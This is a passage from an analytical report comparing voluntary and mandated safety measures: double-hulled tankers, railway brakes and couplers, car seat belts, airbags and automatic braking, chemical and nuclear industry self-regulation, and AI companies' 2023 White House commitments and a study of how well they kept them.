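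He may well have been sincere, but Conoco also had commercial reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Conoco Says It Will Order Oil Tankers With Double Hulls* reported growing pressure on oil companies from politicians and environmentalists, and Congress had been debating a double-hull law since the previous summer. The first of the new ships, the *Patriot*, was to carry Venezuelan and Mexican crude to Conoco's refinery in Louisiana. A single-hulled tanker ordered for that route in 1990 could have been barred from it halfway through its working life. Conoco also kept its existing tankers, and four single-hulled ones were still in use when the *Patriot* entered service in 1992.

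Chevron is a better, though less famous, example of voluntary adoption. In 1993 it received its first double-hulled tanker built since the Act. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Two Companies Add Double Hull Tankers* (1993), that ship was the sixth double-hulled tanker in Chevron's fleet. The other five were presumably built before the Act, when owners had much less reason to expect a mandate.

Finland put a large surcharge on crude oil that arrived in single-hulled ships, which encouraged double hulls without requiring them. An owner could weigh the cost of a second hull against a known charge.

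Most independent owners, who had no petrol stations for angry customers to boycott, felt differently. In June 1990 their association, Intertanko, asked its members to rank ten ways of reducing spills, and the members ranked the complete double hull last, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *API Conference Highlights Tanker Designs, Spill Plans* (1990).

### Ten cents a barrel

By 1996 a double hull added between 10 and 17% to the price of a new tanker. The National Research Council collected these prices from shipbuilders and the trade:

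| Tanker size (deadweight tons) | Single hull | Double hull | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | $30.5m | $33.5m | 10% |
| 105,000 | $36.0m | $42.0m | 17% |
| 153,000 | $44.0m | $51.5m | 17% |
| 300,000 | $70.0m | $80.5m | 15% |

Double-hulled tankers cost 5 to 13% more to run than single-hulled ones, largely because of corrosion. Salt water touches a large area of steel between the hulls, and crews have to keep that steel coated. Over a ship's first 15 years, maintenance and repairs cost 11 to 37% more than for a single hull, depending on the ship's size. Wilding had warned Mersey of much the same problem in 1912.

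Building and running double hulls across the world fleet for 20 years would cost about $30 billion extra, which is about 10 cents per barrel carried, or less than 1% of the price of the delivered oil. The National Research Council's own 1991 estimate was higher, at 16 cents per barrel, and Maritime Reporter recalled that double-hulled tankers had cost 20 to 25% more to build in 1990 and 1991. The extra cost fell as shipyards gained experience, which they got largely because the law had created demand for double hulls.

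Ten cents a barrel was trivial for consumers but not for a single owner, whose competitors could carry the same oil without paying it. From 1992 to 1995 tankers earned only about 60% of what a new ship needed to cover its costs and make a 10% return. Ship brokers told the Council that charterers preferred good tankers when the rates were equal but did not pay more for them. A study of 14,000 charters found higher rates for the largest double-hulled tankers, though from few observations, and the Council judged the difference too small to pay for the extra steel.

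Insurers also gave owners little financial reason to choose double hulls. The mutual clubs that insure owners against spill claims gave double-hulled tankers a token discount from 1992 and withdrew it in February 1996. Insuring the ship itself cost about 6% more for a double-hulled tanker because the ship was worth more. The clubs could easily check whether a tanker had a double hull, so either they expected double hulls to save little on claims or they did not bother to price the savings.

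### How much oil a second hull keeps in

The 1991 committee compared eight designs with a tanker that met the 1978 rules. It imagined a standard mix of accidents, with 60% groundings and 40% collisions, and assumed for the groundings that half happened at 5 knots and half at 10. The table gives the oil that each of four designs would spill as a percentage of the spill from the 1978 tanker, and the extra cost of carrying all oil moved through American waters in such ships:

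| Design | Small tanker | Very large tanker | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double sides only | 133% | 109% | $339m |
| Double bottom only | 66% | 40% | $462m |
| Double hull | 56% | 29% | $712m |
| Mid-deck with double sides | 47% | 28% | $872m |

A double hull would thus cut the spill by 44% in a small tanker and by 71% in a very large one. The National Research Council warned repeatedly that these calculations were rough, but data from later accidents match them fairly well. Regressions on the individual spills that the US Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008 put the average reduction at 62% for tankers and 20% for tank barges. The regressions used the tobit method, which allows for the fact that a spill cannot be smaller than zero.

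That result concerns the size of a spill once a ship has had an accident, so it does not show whether double-hulled ships have more or fewer accidents. Double-hulled tankers were also newer on average, and the regression's estimate of the hull's effect may include effects of other differences between the ships. Still, the range of 44 to 71% looks about right, and it fits the Coast Guard's estimate, quoted in Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, that a double hull would have kept in up to 60% of the oil the *Exxon Valdez* lost.

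Most of the benefit comes from the double bottom. By the committee's estimate, a fleet with double bottoms would keep 2,600 to 4,500 tons of oil out of American waters in a typical year, at a cost of $462 million. Adding the inner side skin would save another 700 to 800 tons for another $250 million, or more than $300,000 a ton. The side skin, which liner owners had left out, was also poor value on a tanker, even counting everyone's losses.

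### Benefits worth a fifth of the cost

In a typical year of the 1980s, groundings and collisions spilled about 7,500 tons of oil in American waters. The committee estimated that complete double hulls would have prevented 3,300 to 5,300 tons of this, at a cost of $134,000 to $216,000 a ton. In studies of earlier spills, the estimated harm, including clean-up, ranged from $12,000 to $68,000 a ton, and the figure for the *Exxon Valdez* spill might reach $90,000. In a year as bad as the worst of the decade, with 40,000 tons spilled, preventing a ton would cost only $25,000 to $40,000, which would make double hulls a bargain that year, but owners have to pay for them every year.

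*The economics of double-hulled tankers* (Brown and Savage, 1996) is a full cost-benefit analysis of the American rule. In the most probable case, the benefits were only 20% of the costs. Even if double hulls prevented all spills from groundings and collisions, and every gallon did as much damage as a gallon from the *Exxon Valdez*, the benefits would be less than half of the costs.

The first result is easy to believe. If a ton of spilled oil does $30,000 of harm, the benefits are 14 to 22% of the costs by the 1991 committee's figures. The second result depends more on the inputs. With the committee's figures, preventing all 7,500 tons at $90,000 a ton would be worth $675 million a year, nearly as much as the $712 million cost. If double hulls cost only 10 cents a barrel, as the Council estimated in 1998, the cost of preventing a ton drops to roughly $84,000 to $135,000, which is still well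 above most estimates of the harm.

By the usual measures, society as well as the owners came out ahead when tankers had single hulls. The absence of double hulls before 1990 is therefore a weak example for the prediction about AI, which assumes that owners skipped a worthwhile precaution because the harm fell on others. It is still a good example of owners refusing to pay for other people's safety.

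There is still a respectable case for requiring double hulls. Nobody knows what a clean coastline is worth to people who never visit it, and the estimates mostly left that out or guessed. The 1991 committee also suggested thinking of double hulls as insurance, for which people willingly pay more than their average loss. A voter could reasonably pay less than 1% more for oil to make another *Exxon Valdez* less likely. But this argument rests on a dislike of disasters, since the average spill does not justify the cost.

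### The rival design

Critics of the double hull had safety objections as well as financial ones. The space between the hulls can fill with explosive vapour if cargo leaks into it. When the outer hull tears, that space floods, and the ship may settle on the rocks or sink with all its cargo. Oil & Gas Journal's *Comment: Double Hulls, Double Bottoms* cited a calculation by the builders of the *Exxon Valdez* that, with a double bottom, the ship might have sunk in three out of five scenarios. The Shipbuilders Council of America (1990), whose members stood to build the replacement tankers, replied that several of the critics' arguments were based on incorrect facts.

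The tanker engineer Jack Devanney later argued that double hulls miss the main problem, because most of the pollution comes from accidents violent enough to penetrate both hulls. The *Erika* and *Prestige* spills lend some support to a related objection, that double hulls do less about other causes of spills, since neither resulted from a collision or grounding. However, groundings and collisions accounted for more than 80% of the oil spilled in American waters in the 1980s, and the Coast Guard's later records show that double hulls had a large benefit in real accidents. Devanney's objection is stronger against the claim, common in 1990, that double hulls would prevent nearly all spills.

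The most serious alternative was the mid-deck tanker, which the Japanese firm Mitsubishi promoted. It has wide ballast tanks along the sides but only a single bottom, and a horizontal deck divides each cargo tank into an upper and a lower part. The design uses the pressure of the sea to keep the oil in if the bottom tears. Suppose the oil in an ordinary tank stands 25 metres above the bottom of a ship that draws 20 metres. A cubic metre of crude oil weighs about 0.86 tons and one of sea water 1.025 tons. At a hole in the bottom, the oil pushes down with 21.5 tons per square metre and the sea pushes up with 20.5, so oil runs out until its level has dropped by about 1.2 metres. With a deck halfway up the tank, only 12.5 metres of oil stand above the hole and push down with less than 11 tons per square metre, so sea water comes in and holds the oil up.

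William Gray, a tanker specialist who favoured the mid-deck design, said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* that physics protected the lower cargo. The 1991 committee's estimates slightly support him on spills, but suggest that the mid-deck would cost more. In December 1992 the Coast Guard advised Congress to keep allowing only double hulls. IMO accepted mid-deck tankers, but few owners would order a ship that could not enter American ports, and the design never caught on.

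The law required two hulls but said little about their internal layout, and many owners saved money by leaving out the longitudinal bulkhead that divided the cargo tanks. In 1998 the National Research Council found that more than half of the double-hulled tankers below 160,000 tons had undivided tanks. On average these ships would spill about twice as much oil as double-hulled tankers with divided tanks, and in the most extreme accidents they did worse than single-hulled ones. Four of the nineteen designs the council examined could also become unstable while loading, and several ships had already done so at the quay.

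### Liability came first

The Oil Pollution Act also raised the federal limit on a tanker owner's liability for spills from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, or from about $14 million to $114 million for a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*. It left states free to impose higher or even unlimited liability. *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* (Price, 1991) described the dilemma this created for owners.

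Spills in American waters fell soon afterwards. Between 1991 and 1995 no tanker spilled more than a million gallons there, and tankers caused only about 10% of the oil pollution from vessels. Double hulls cannot explain this, because the law did not force the first single-hulled ships out until 1995. The National Research Council credited owners' new fear of the financial consequences of a spill, along with stricter inspections by ports, charterers and classification societies. It could not determine how much each contributed, partly because the Coast Guard kept its spill records differently from year to year. Spill rates had also been falling before the Act, according to PWSRCAC's *double hull tanker review*, written for a citizens' council that oversees oil shipping where the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

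Owners who faced larger claims thus seem to have become more careful, as the theory predicts, but mainly by changing how they ran their ships. That was sensible if careful navigation prevented more oil spills per dollar than double hulls did. *Dynamic Economic Analysis of Marine Pollution Prevention Technologies* (Jin, Kite-Powell and Broadus, 1994) compared double hulls with electronic charts, which show a ship's position as it moves, and found that the charts might be far more cost-effective.

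Seven major oil companies cut their own fleets from 599 ships in 1973 to 184 in 1994. They had several reasons, but the Council thought that avoiding liability was a major reason some of them left the business. Oil then travelled more often in ships whose owners had fewer assets to lose, which weakened the deterrent effect of liability.

Good procedures can also lapse. According to recommendations in the files of the Alaska Legislature, voluntary measures "are often ignored as memories fade unless backed up by state regulation". A second hull stays in place after memories fade, an advantage that the cost-benefit studies did not count.

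### Tankers without the mandate

The 4% share in 1990 shows what owners did when liability was low and no mandate existed. It cannot simply be projected forward to estimate how many tankers would have double hulls today if no law had required them, because liability rose, oil companies came under public pressure, and Japan and Finland were trying to attract better ships. Operators also told the National Research Council that double-hulled tankers had the modest side benefit of unloading faster and being easier to clean. These factors might have slowly raised the share over several decades, even without the law.

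The mandate was only partly in force in May 1992, but the orders from then are still an imperfect measure of voluntary demand. Many owners probably ordered double hulls because they expected other countries to follow the United States, which makes the 28% figure too high. But very low freight rates also pushed the figure down, because owners who could barely pay for a new ship were unlikely to add a second hull. After July 1993 the figures show almost nothing about what owners wanted, because every large new tanker needed a double hull or an approved alternative.

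Even with the mandate, the switch took more than 20 years, according to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds. Replacement was especially slow on the route from Alaska to other American ports, the trade that had prompted the law. The first new tanker built for that route after the Act did not enter service until 2001. American law reserves the route for ships built in the United States, which cost far more. By making replacements more expensive, this restriction may have kept some old single-hulled ships in service longer.

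Bulk carriers, which transport ore, coal and grain, give a rough idea of what happens without a legal requirement. MarineLink reported that IMO members voted 32 to 22, with 15 abstentions, against requiring double sides on new bulk carriers. These ships usually have double bottoms, which hold ballast, but owners can still choose a single skin along the sides, and many do.

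## Comparisons with other industries: safety features before they were compulsory

Shipping may be unusually slow to adopt safety features, because a hull lasts for decades and customers shipping grain never see it. Railways, carmakers, chemical companies and nuclear operators faced similar decisions, and some paid for precautions long before the law required them.

### Air brakes for passengers, hand brakes for freight

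The driver of an American freight train in the 1870s could not brake the whole train himself. Brakemen slowed it by climbing along the roofs of the moving cars and turning a brake wheel on each. To join two cars, a trainman stood between them as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. In 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993). Coupling accounted for 44% of all casualties among railway workers, and people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

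Inventors had solved both problems by then. An automatic coupler locked when two cars met, so nobody had to stand between them. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. It used compressed air from the locomotive to brake every car at once. A later, automatic version applied the brakes when air pressure dropped, so it also stopped a train that had broken apart. Westinghouse had trouble persuading railway officials that air could stop a train, but Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* counts 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars with the automatic brake by 1880.

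By 1889, 95% of American passenger cars had automatic air brakes, although no federal law required them. Fewer than 8% of freight cars did. The same companies bought both kinds of car, so they knew about the brakes but had stronger reasons to fit them to passenger cars. Passenger wrecks killed customers, made the newspapers and frightened other people off the trains. Better brakes also let passenger trains run faster. The men hurt on freight trains were employees, and courts usually held that they had accepted the dangers of the job, so their injuries cost the railway little.

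Part of the gap arose because freight cars moved between companies, not because of who got hurt. An air brake works only if every car ahead of it carries the air pipe, and an automatic coupler works only if it fits the coupler on the next car. A railway that equipped its own cars would soon see them in other companies' trains, where the new brakes were useless, and would get unequipped cars in exchange. Inventors made this worse by submitting a great many incompatible couplers to the Patent Office, until the Master Car Builders' Association adopted a standard outline. Webb, in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, put the share of railway equipment with automatic couplers in 1889 at less than 8%.

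Railways generally opposed safety laws because of the cost and the disruption to their trains. Some later supported a federal law because the states had begun to pass conflicting ones. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. From January 1898, it required automatic couplers and enough air-braked cars in each train for the driver to control it. The Act set a fine of $100 for each violation, and railways could no longer avoid paying for injuries by arguing that a man hurt by unlawful equipment had accepted the risk by staying in his job. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, railways could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service during the depression that followed, so the government put off full enforcement until August 1900.

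By 1910, 99.3% of equipment had automatic couplers and 98.7% of freight cars had train brakes. McDonald's figures imply that coupling injuries fell from 49 per thousand trainmen in 1893 to 11 in 1902, and stayed near that level until 1908. The law probably contributed less to this fall than those numbers suggest, because more than a third of the fall came in the first year, too soon for new couplers to explain much of it, and the depression had cut traffic.

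Still, little else could have converted a million freight cars so quickly. The Act gave every railway the same deadline, which helped even companies that wanted the new equipment but saw no point in buying it alone. Shipowners didn't need a law for that reason, since a double hull works whether or not other ships have one.

### Ford's seat belts and General Motors' airbags

For the 1956 model year, Ford included stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub as standard, sold seat belts and padded dashboards as options, and advertised all these features. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, as it had in 1955, so the result was weak evidence for the conclusion people in the industry drew from it, that safety does not sell. But most buyers did not order seat belts. Estimates of how many did range from one in fifty to one in seven.

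Most American carmakers made front lap belts standard from the 1964 model year, after several states had begun to require them, and a federal rule followed in 1968. But *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) put belt use at less than 20% of occupants, even though studies had shown that belts were highly effective. The person who leaves off a belt bears most of the harm, so this is another case of prevention spreading slowly even when it benefits the people who adopt it. Belt use rose from 11% in 1980 to around 60% in the mid-1990s, by which time every state except New Hampshire had some kind of law requiring it.

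Airbags work without the driver having to do anything. In 1973 General Motors told the government that it was cutting its planned production of airbag cars for the next two model years from a million to 150,000. It blamed tooling problems and the way the government set standards. A court had also recently set back a rule that would have favoured airbags. The company built about 10,000 airbag cars, all large models, between 1974 and 1976. It then stopped, citing a lack of demand, though its officials later admitted that it had done little to promote them.

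Ten thousand cars were too few to test what buyers wanted, and hardly anyone knew someone who had been saved by an airbag. By 1990 that was changing. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes a crash in Virginia that March, when two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop at a combined speed of 70 miles an hour. Both cars had airbags, and both drivers walked away with minor injuries, though one was not wearing a seat belt.

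Stories like this seem to have increased demand for airbags. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about real experiences from the media and friends. They concluded that the market had generally worked efficiently. By 1992, more than half of new cars had at least one airbag.

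Given the timing, that conclusion gives the market too much credit. From the 1987 model year, the government required a growing share of new cars to protect front-seat occupants automatically, with either an airbag or a belt that fastened itself. In 1991 Congress set a date for airbags in every new car. Buyers may well have chosen the airbag over the automatic belt, as Mannering and Winston's result suggests, but the law already required carmakers to offer one or the other. Nobody knows how long General Motors and its competitors would have waited without that requirement.

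High uptake may also do less good than engineers expect. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to get airbags and antilock brakes, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. At the least, early buyers of a safety feature are more safety-conscious than most people, so simply comparing their accidents with everyone else's would make the feature look more effective than it is.

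### Automatic braking, a promise that carmakers kept

Automatic emergency braking is the strongest counterexample to the claim that firms wait for a law. Radar or cameras detect a car ahead, and the system brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016 twenty carmakers, with more than 99% of the American market, promised to make it standard on nearly all cars and light trucks by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans by September 2025. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

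The monitoring was simple. According to IIHS (2016), each company would submit a letter of commitment and a progress figure every year, to be posted on a public government website. *Consumer Reports* helped track progress. The companies supplied their own numbers, but a false one would have been risky because anyone could check whether a new car had automatic brakes.

Progress was uneven. By August 2020 ten of the twenty had passed the 95% target, while five equipped less than half of their vehicles, as reported in IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, went from 43% in 2021 to 96% in 2022, a jump that IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) singled out. Others left it later still:

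| Share of light vehicles with automatic braking | Year to August 2022 | Year to August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 73% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 75% | 99% |
| Maserati | 71% | 96% |
| Porsche | 70% | 96% |

With these four and Kia, all twenty automakers had met the target, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). These late gains suggest that the public deadline had some effect, because four companies would be unlikely to have gained more than 20 points in the same twelve months if they had only been following demand.

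The standard they met was low. A car qualified if its automatic brakes cut its speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. In Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016), Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety predicted that such weak brakes would save few lives, if any. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) similarly noted that the vast majority of deaths occur in crashes above 25 mph. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking of some kind, but only about 65% could pass the harder test in the government's safety ratings.

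Low-speed crashes still hurt people, and IIHS research found that automatic emergency braking, combined with a collision warning, cut rear-end crashes by half. The pledge was therefore worth having, though more for preventing whiplash and vehicle damage than for preventing deaths.

The pledge also let carmakers average across their ranges, so a company could meet the final target by equipping 95% of its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, even if many of the heaviest had no automatic braking. In 2023 General Motors had equipped just 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, yet its overall figure already met the target. The gap was in the pickups and vans that do the most damage to whatever they hit. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), Stellantis equipped all of its vehicles in that weight range in the year to August 2026, which brought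 the industry to the pledge's last milestone.

Almost every term in the adoption condition favoured these brakes. They protected the buyer as well as the car in front, insurers talked of discounts, and both the government and *Consumer Reports* gave credit for them. The hardware was cheap. NHTSA estimated that upgrading the whole fleet to a much stricter standard would cost $354 million a year, or less than $25 a vehicle. Nearly every carmaker signed, so none had to fear losing sales to a cheaper rival without the brakes. A law was also in prospect, though NHTSA did not expect it could enforce one before 2025.

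Pedestrian detection is a harder test of voluntary adoption because it protects people outside the car. NHTSA doubted that ratings would spread it as quickly. But IIHS made it a condition of its awards, and by 2023 *Consumer Reports* found that new cars typically had it. The awards in effect gave carmakers a side benefit for protecting pedestrians.

Congress ordered a compulsory standard for automatic emergency braking in November 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024. From September 2029, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year, with benefits at least 17 times the cost. In January 2025 the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued to overturn the rule. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking*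 (2025), the association said the industry had already met its voluntary pledge and objected that only one vehicle in NHTSA's own tests had met the new stopping requirements.

A kept promise had thus become an argument against a stricter law. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) found it still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031, but the 2029 deadline stands until the proposal is final. The agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reported that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light, so the technical objection has some merit.

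### A chemical code without inspectors

Outsiders can easily see whether a car has automatic brakes, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a chemical company manages its waste carefully. This difficulty weakened the chemical industry's best-known voluntary programme.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observed that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks dangerous.

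The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste continually but didn't specify by how much. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider checked. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the program's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

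*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other firms. It covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They began with each facility's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by danger so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally release. They scored each facility against that estimate, and one that released more counted as dirty for its kind. They averaged these scores to grade how well each firm managed its plants, regardless of what it made, and used the yearly change in that grade to measure its improvement.

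Members were bigger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more for their type of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly. The industry's total weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up once the programme began, but only among firms outside it, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox thought the programme might have helped mainly by drawing campaigners' and neighbours' attention to firms that had not joined.

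The finding that members did worse is weaker than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that method relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The programme's codes also covered safety, and Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found fewer accidents at members' plants than at comparable non-member plants. A company that neglected the pollution code may therefore still have taken the safety code seriously.

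Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traced the weakness of such programmes to shared reputation. One member's bad conduct harms the whole industry's reputation, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

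### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear operators also had a shared reputation to protect, but they founded a body with much more power over its members. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and by the end of that year the companies that ran the country's reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, inspect each plant and give it a numerical grade. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as unique because the industry oversees it while letting it put pressure on any member.

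King and Lenox compared the two programmes, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful. INPO had fewer companies to deal with, and regulation shielded them from competition, so a utility could spend more on safety without losing customers. INPO also had the backing of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the Commission ordered a shutdown.

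People inside the industry put more weight on the involvement of chief executives. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, the chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant, called it the key to INPO's success. Executives from every nuclear station take part and face harsh criticism from their peers in private. Ellis, a former head of INPO, also listed executive involvement as a reason for its success, along with independence and the effect of grades on insurance rates. But chemical executives met and compared notes too, so embarrassment among peers is unlikely to be enough on its own.

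Devanney, the engineer who also criticised double-hulled tankers, argues in *Why is INPO far more effective than* that insurance made INPO effective. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor operators to contribute if one operator's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. The point about access to insurance is persuasive. The shared bill is less convincing as a motive, at least in 1979, when the law limited each contribution to $5 million a reactor. Operators had far more to lose if another accident led the government to close every plant.

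The utilities also stood to gain by selling more electricity. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, enough for a plant to sell about 50% more electricity. INPO was not responsible for all of that improvement, and running time is not a measure of safety, but many of the faults that lead to accidents also shut plants down.

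INPO's influence may not extend to new kinds of company. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that in April 2026 several nuclear startups were balking at joining. Unlike the utilities that founded INPO, startups compete with one another for investors and customers.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who got hurt without it | Cost | Side benefit | Uptake without a federal mandate | What changed it |
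|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brakes, passenger trains | passengers, crew | moderate | faster trains | 95% of cars in 1889 | fear of wrecks; speed |
| Air brakes, freight trains | trainmen | high, for about a million cars | heavier trains, once most cars had them | under 8% in 1889 | 1893 Act |
| Automatic couplers | trainmen | high, as above | stronger joints for heavy cars | under 8% in 1889 | common standard; 1893 Act |
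| Seat belts, Ford 1956 | occupants | small extra charge | none | 2 to 14% of buyers | state laws, then a federal rule |
| Airbags, General Motors 1974–76 | occupants | a few hundred dollars | none | about 10,000 cars | later rule; word of mouth |
| Automatic braking | people in both cars | low | ratings, possible insurance discounts | about 90% of new vehicles in 2022 | public pledge |
| Responsible Care | neighbours, workers | whatever each member chose | better reputation | 160 of about 1,500 firms by 1996 | outside checks, after criticism |
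| INPO | the public, other operators | inspections, loaned staff | more running time | every operator | Three Mile Island |

Side benefits predict fairly well whether a safety feature will spread before it is compulsory. Rear-view cameras mostly protect people behind the car, but they also make parking easier, and most new vehicles had them before the law required it. The freight brake is an exception. It let railways run heavier trains but still spread slowly, because the benefit came only when most freight cars had it.

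The evidence on liability is weaker. Railways rarely compensated injured trainmen and did little to protect them, as the theory predicts, but the 1893 Act changed both their liability and their equipment, so nobody can separate the two effects. The evidence better supports the theory on whether outsiders can check a feature. Someone could tell good performance from bad with automatic braking and INPO, but not with Responsible Care. The results did not have to be public, since INPO keeps its grades confidential, but a bad result had to have consequences for the firm.

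Carmakers made their braking pledge while a law looked likely but some years off, which also fits. General Motors' promise on airbags weakened as the threat of a law receded. The braking pledge is a poor test of whether promises last, because carmakers fulfilled it by building equipment into cars. None of these industries was racing to be first with a new technology, so they don't test the prediction about races.

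### Quiet successes and late laws

Anyone who collects cases like these will tend to find failures, because the features companies resist lead to hearings, lawsuits and angry books, while those they adopt without a fight leave little record. By the mid-1880s, railway trade journals covered how to maintain the air brakes on passenger trains, no longer whether to fit them. Few people now think of that as a story about safety. Similarly, the double bottom dropped out of the legend of the *Great Eastern* once it had become an ordinary part of a steamer.

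Laws add to the confusion because they often come after a feature has spread. A legislature meets less resistance when it requires what most firms already do. Lap belts were standard on most American cars four years before the federal rule, and more than half of new cars had an airbag well before the law required one in every new car. If the braking rule takes effect in 2031, a historian with only a list of legal dates could wrongly conclude that carmakers resisted for fifteen years after their pledge. Conversely, firms that expect a law may comply early, as some tanker owners probably did in 1992, and then get credit for acting voluntarily.

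Choosing features before anyone knows how they will turn out would avoid much of this bias. NHTSA's ratings programme comes close, because the agency adds technologies to it while they are still optional. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skidding, and rear-view cameras each reached about 70% of new vehicles while in the programme, and braking systems that could pass its tests reached about 65%. These are only three technologies, and NHTSA picked the figures to argue for a mandate, but none of the three is a famous failure or a famous success.

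## Records of company conduct: which voluntary AI safety measures have been adopted and kept

Since 2023, frontier developers have put many of their safety promises in writing. The selection problem affects these promises less than it affects famous cases in other industries, because the companies named the measures before anyone knew which ones they would carry out. Researchers who later checked have found a good deal of voluntary safety work, mostly on measures that cost little or help sell the product.

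### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect the files that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, report on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

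The administration meant the commitments to fill a gap while it pressed Congress for a law. Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing. James Steyer, who ran the nonprofit Common Sense Media, predicted trouble, saying that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge".

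*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looks for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

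The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which is plausible because a list of a model's abilities also advertises it. Reporting limitations does not help sell a model, and even OpenAI did not earn the point for it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

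Companies scored worst on protecting model files, with an average of 17%, and eleven scored zero. This is surprising because developers have obvious commercial reasons to keep the files from rivals. Part of the reason is that companies don't like to describe their security in public, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of disclosure as well as a lack of protection. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two-thirds of the points, so secrecy does not fully excuse the zeros. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme to catch employees who might steal the files.

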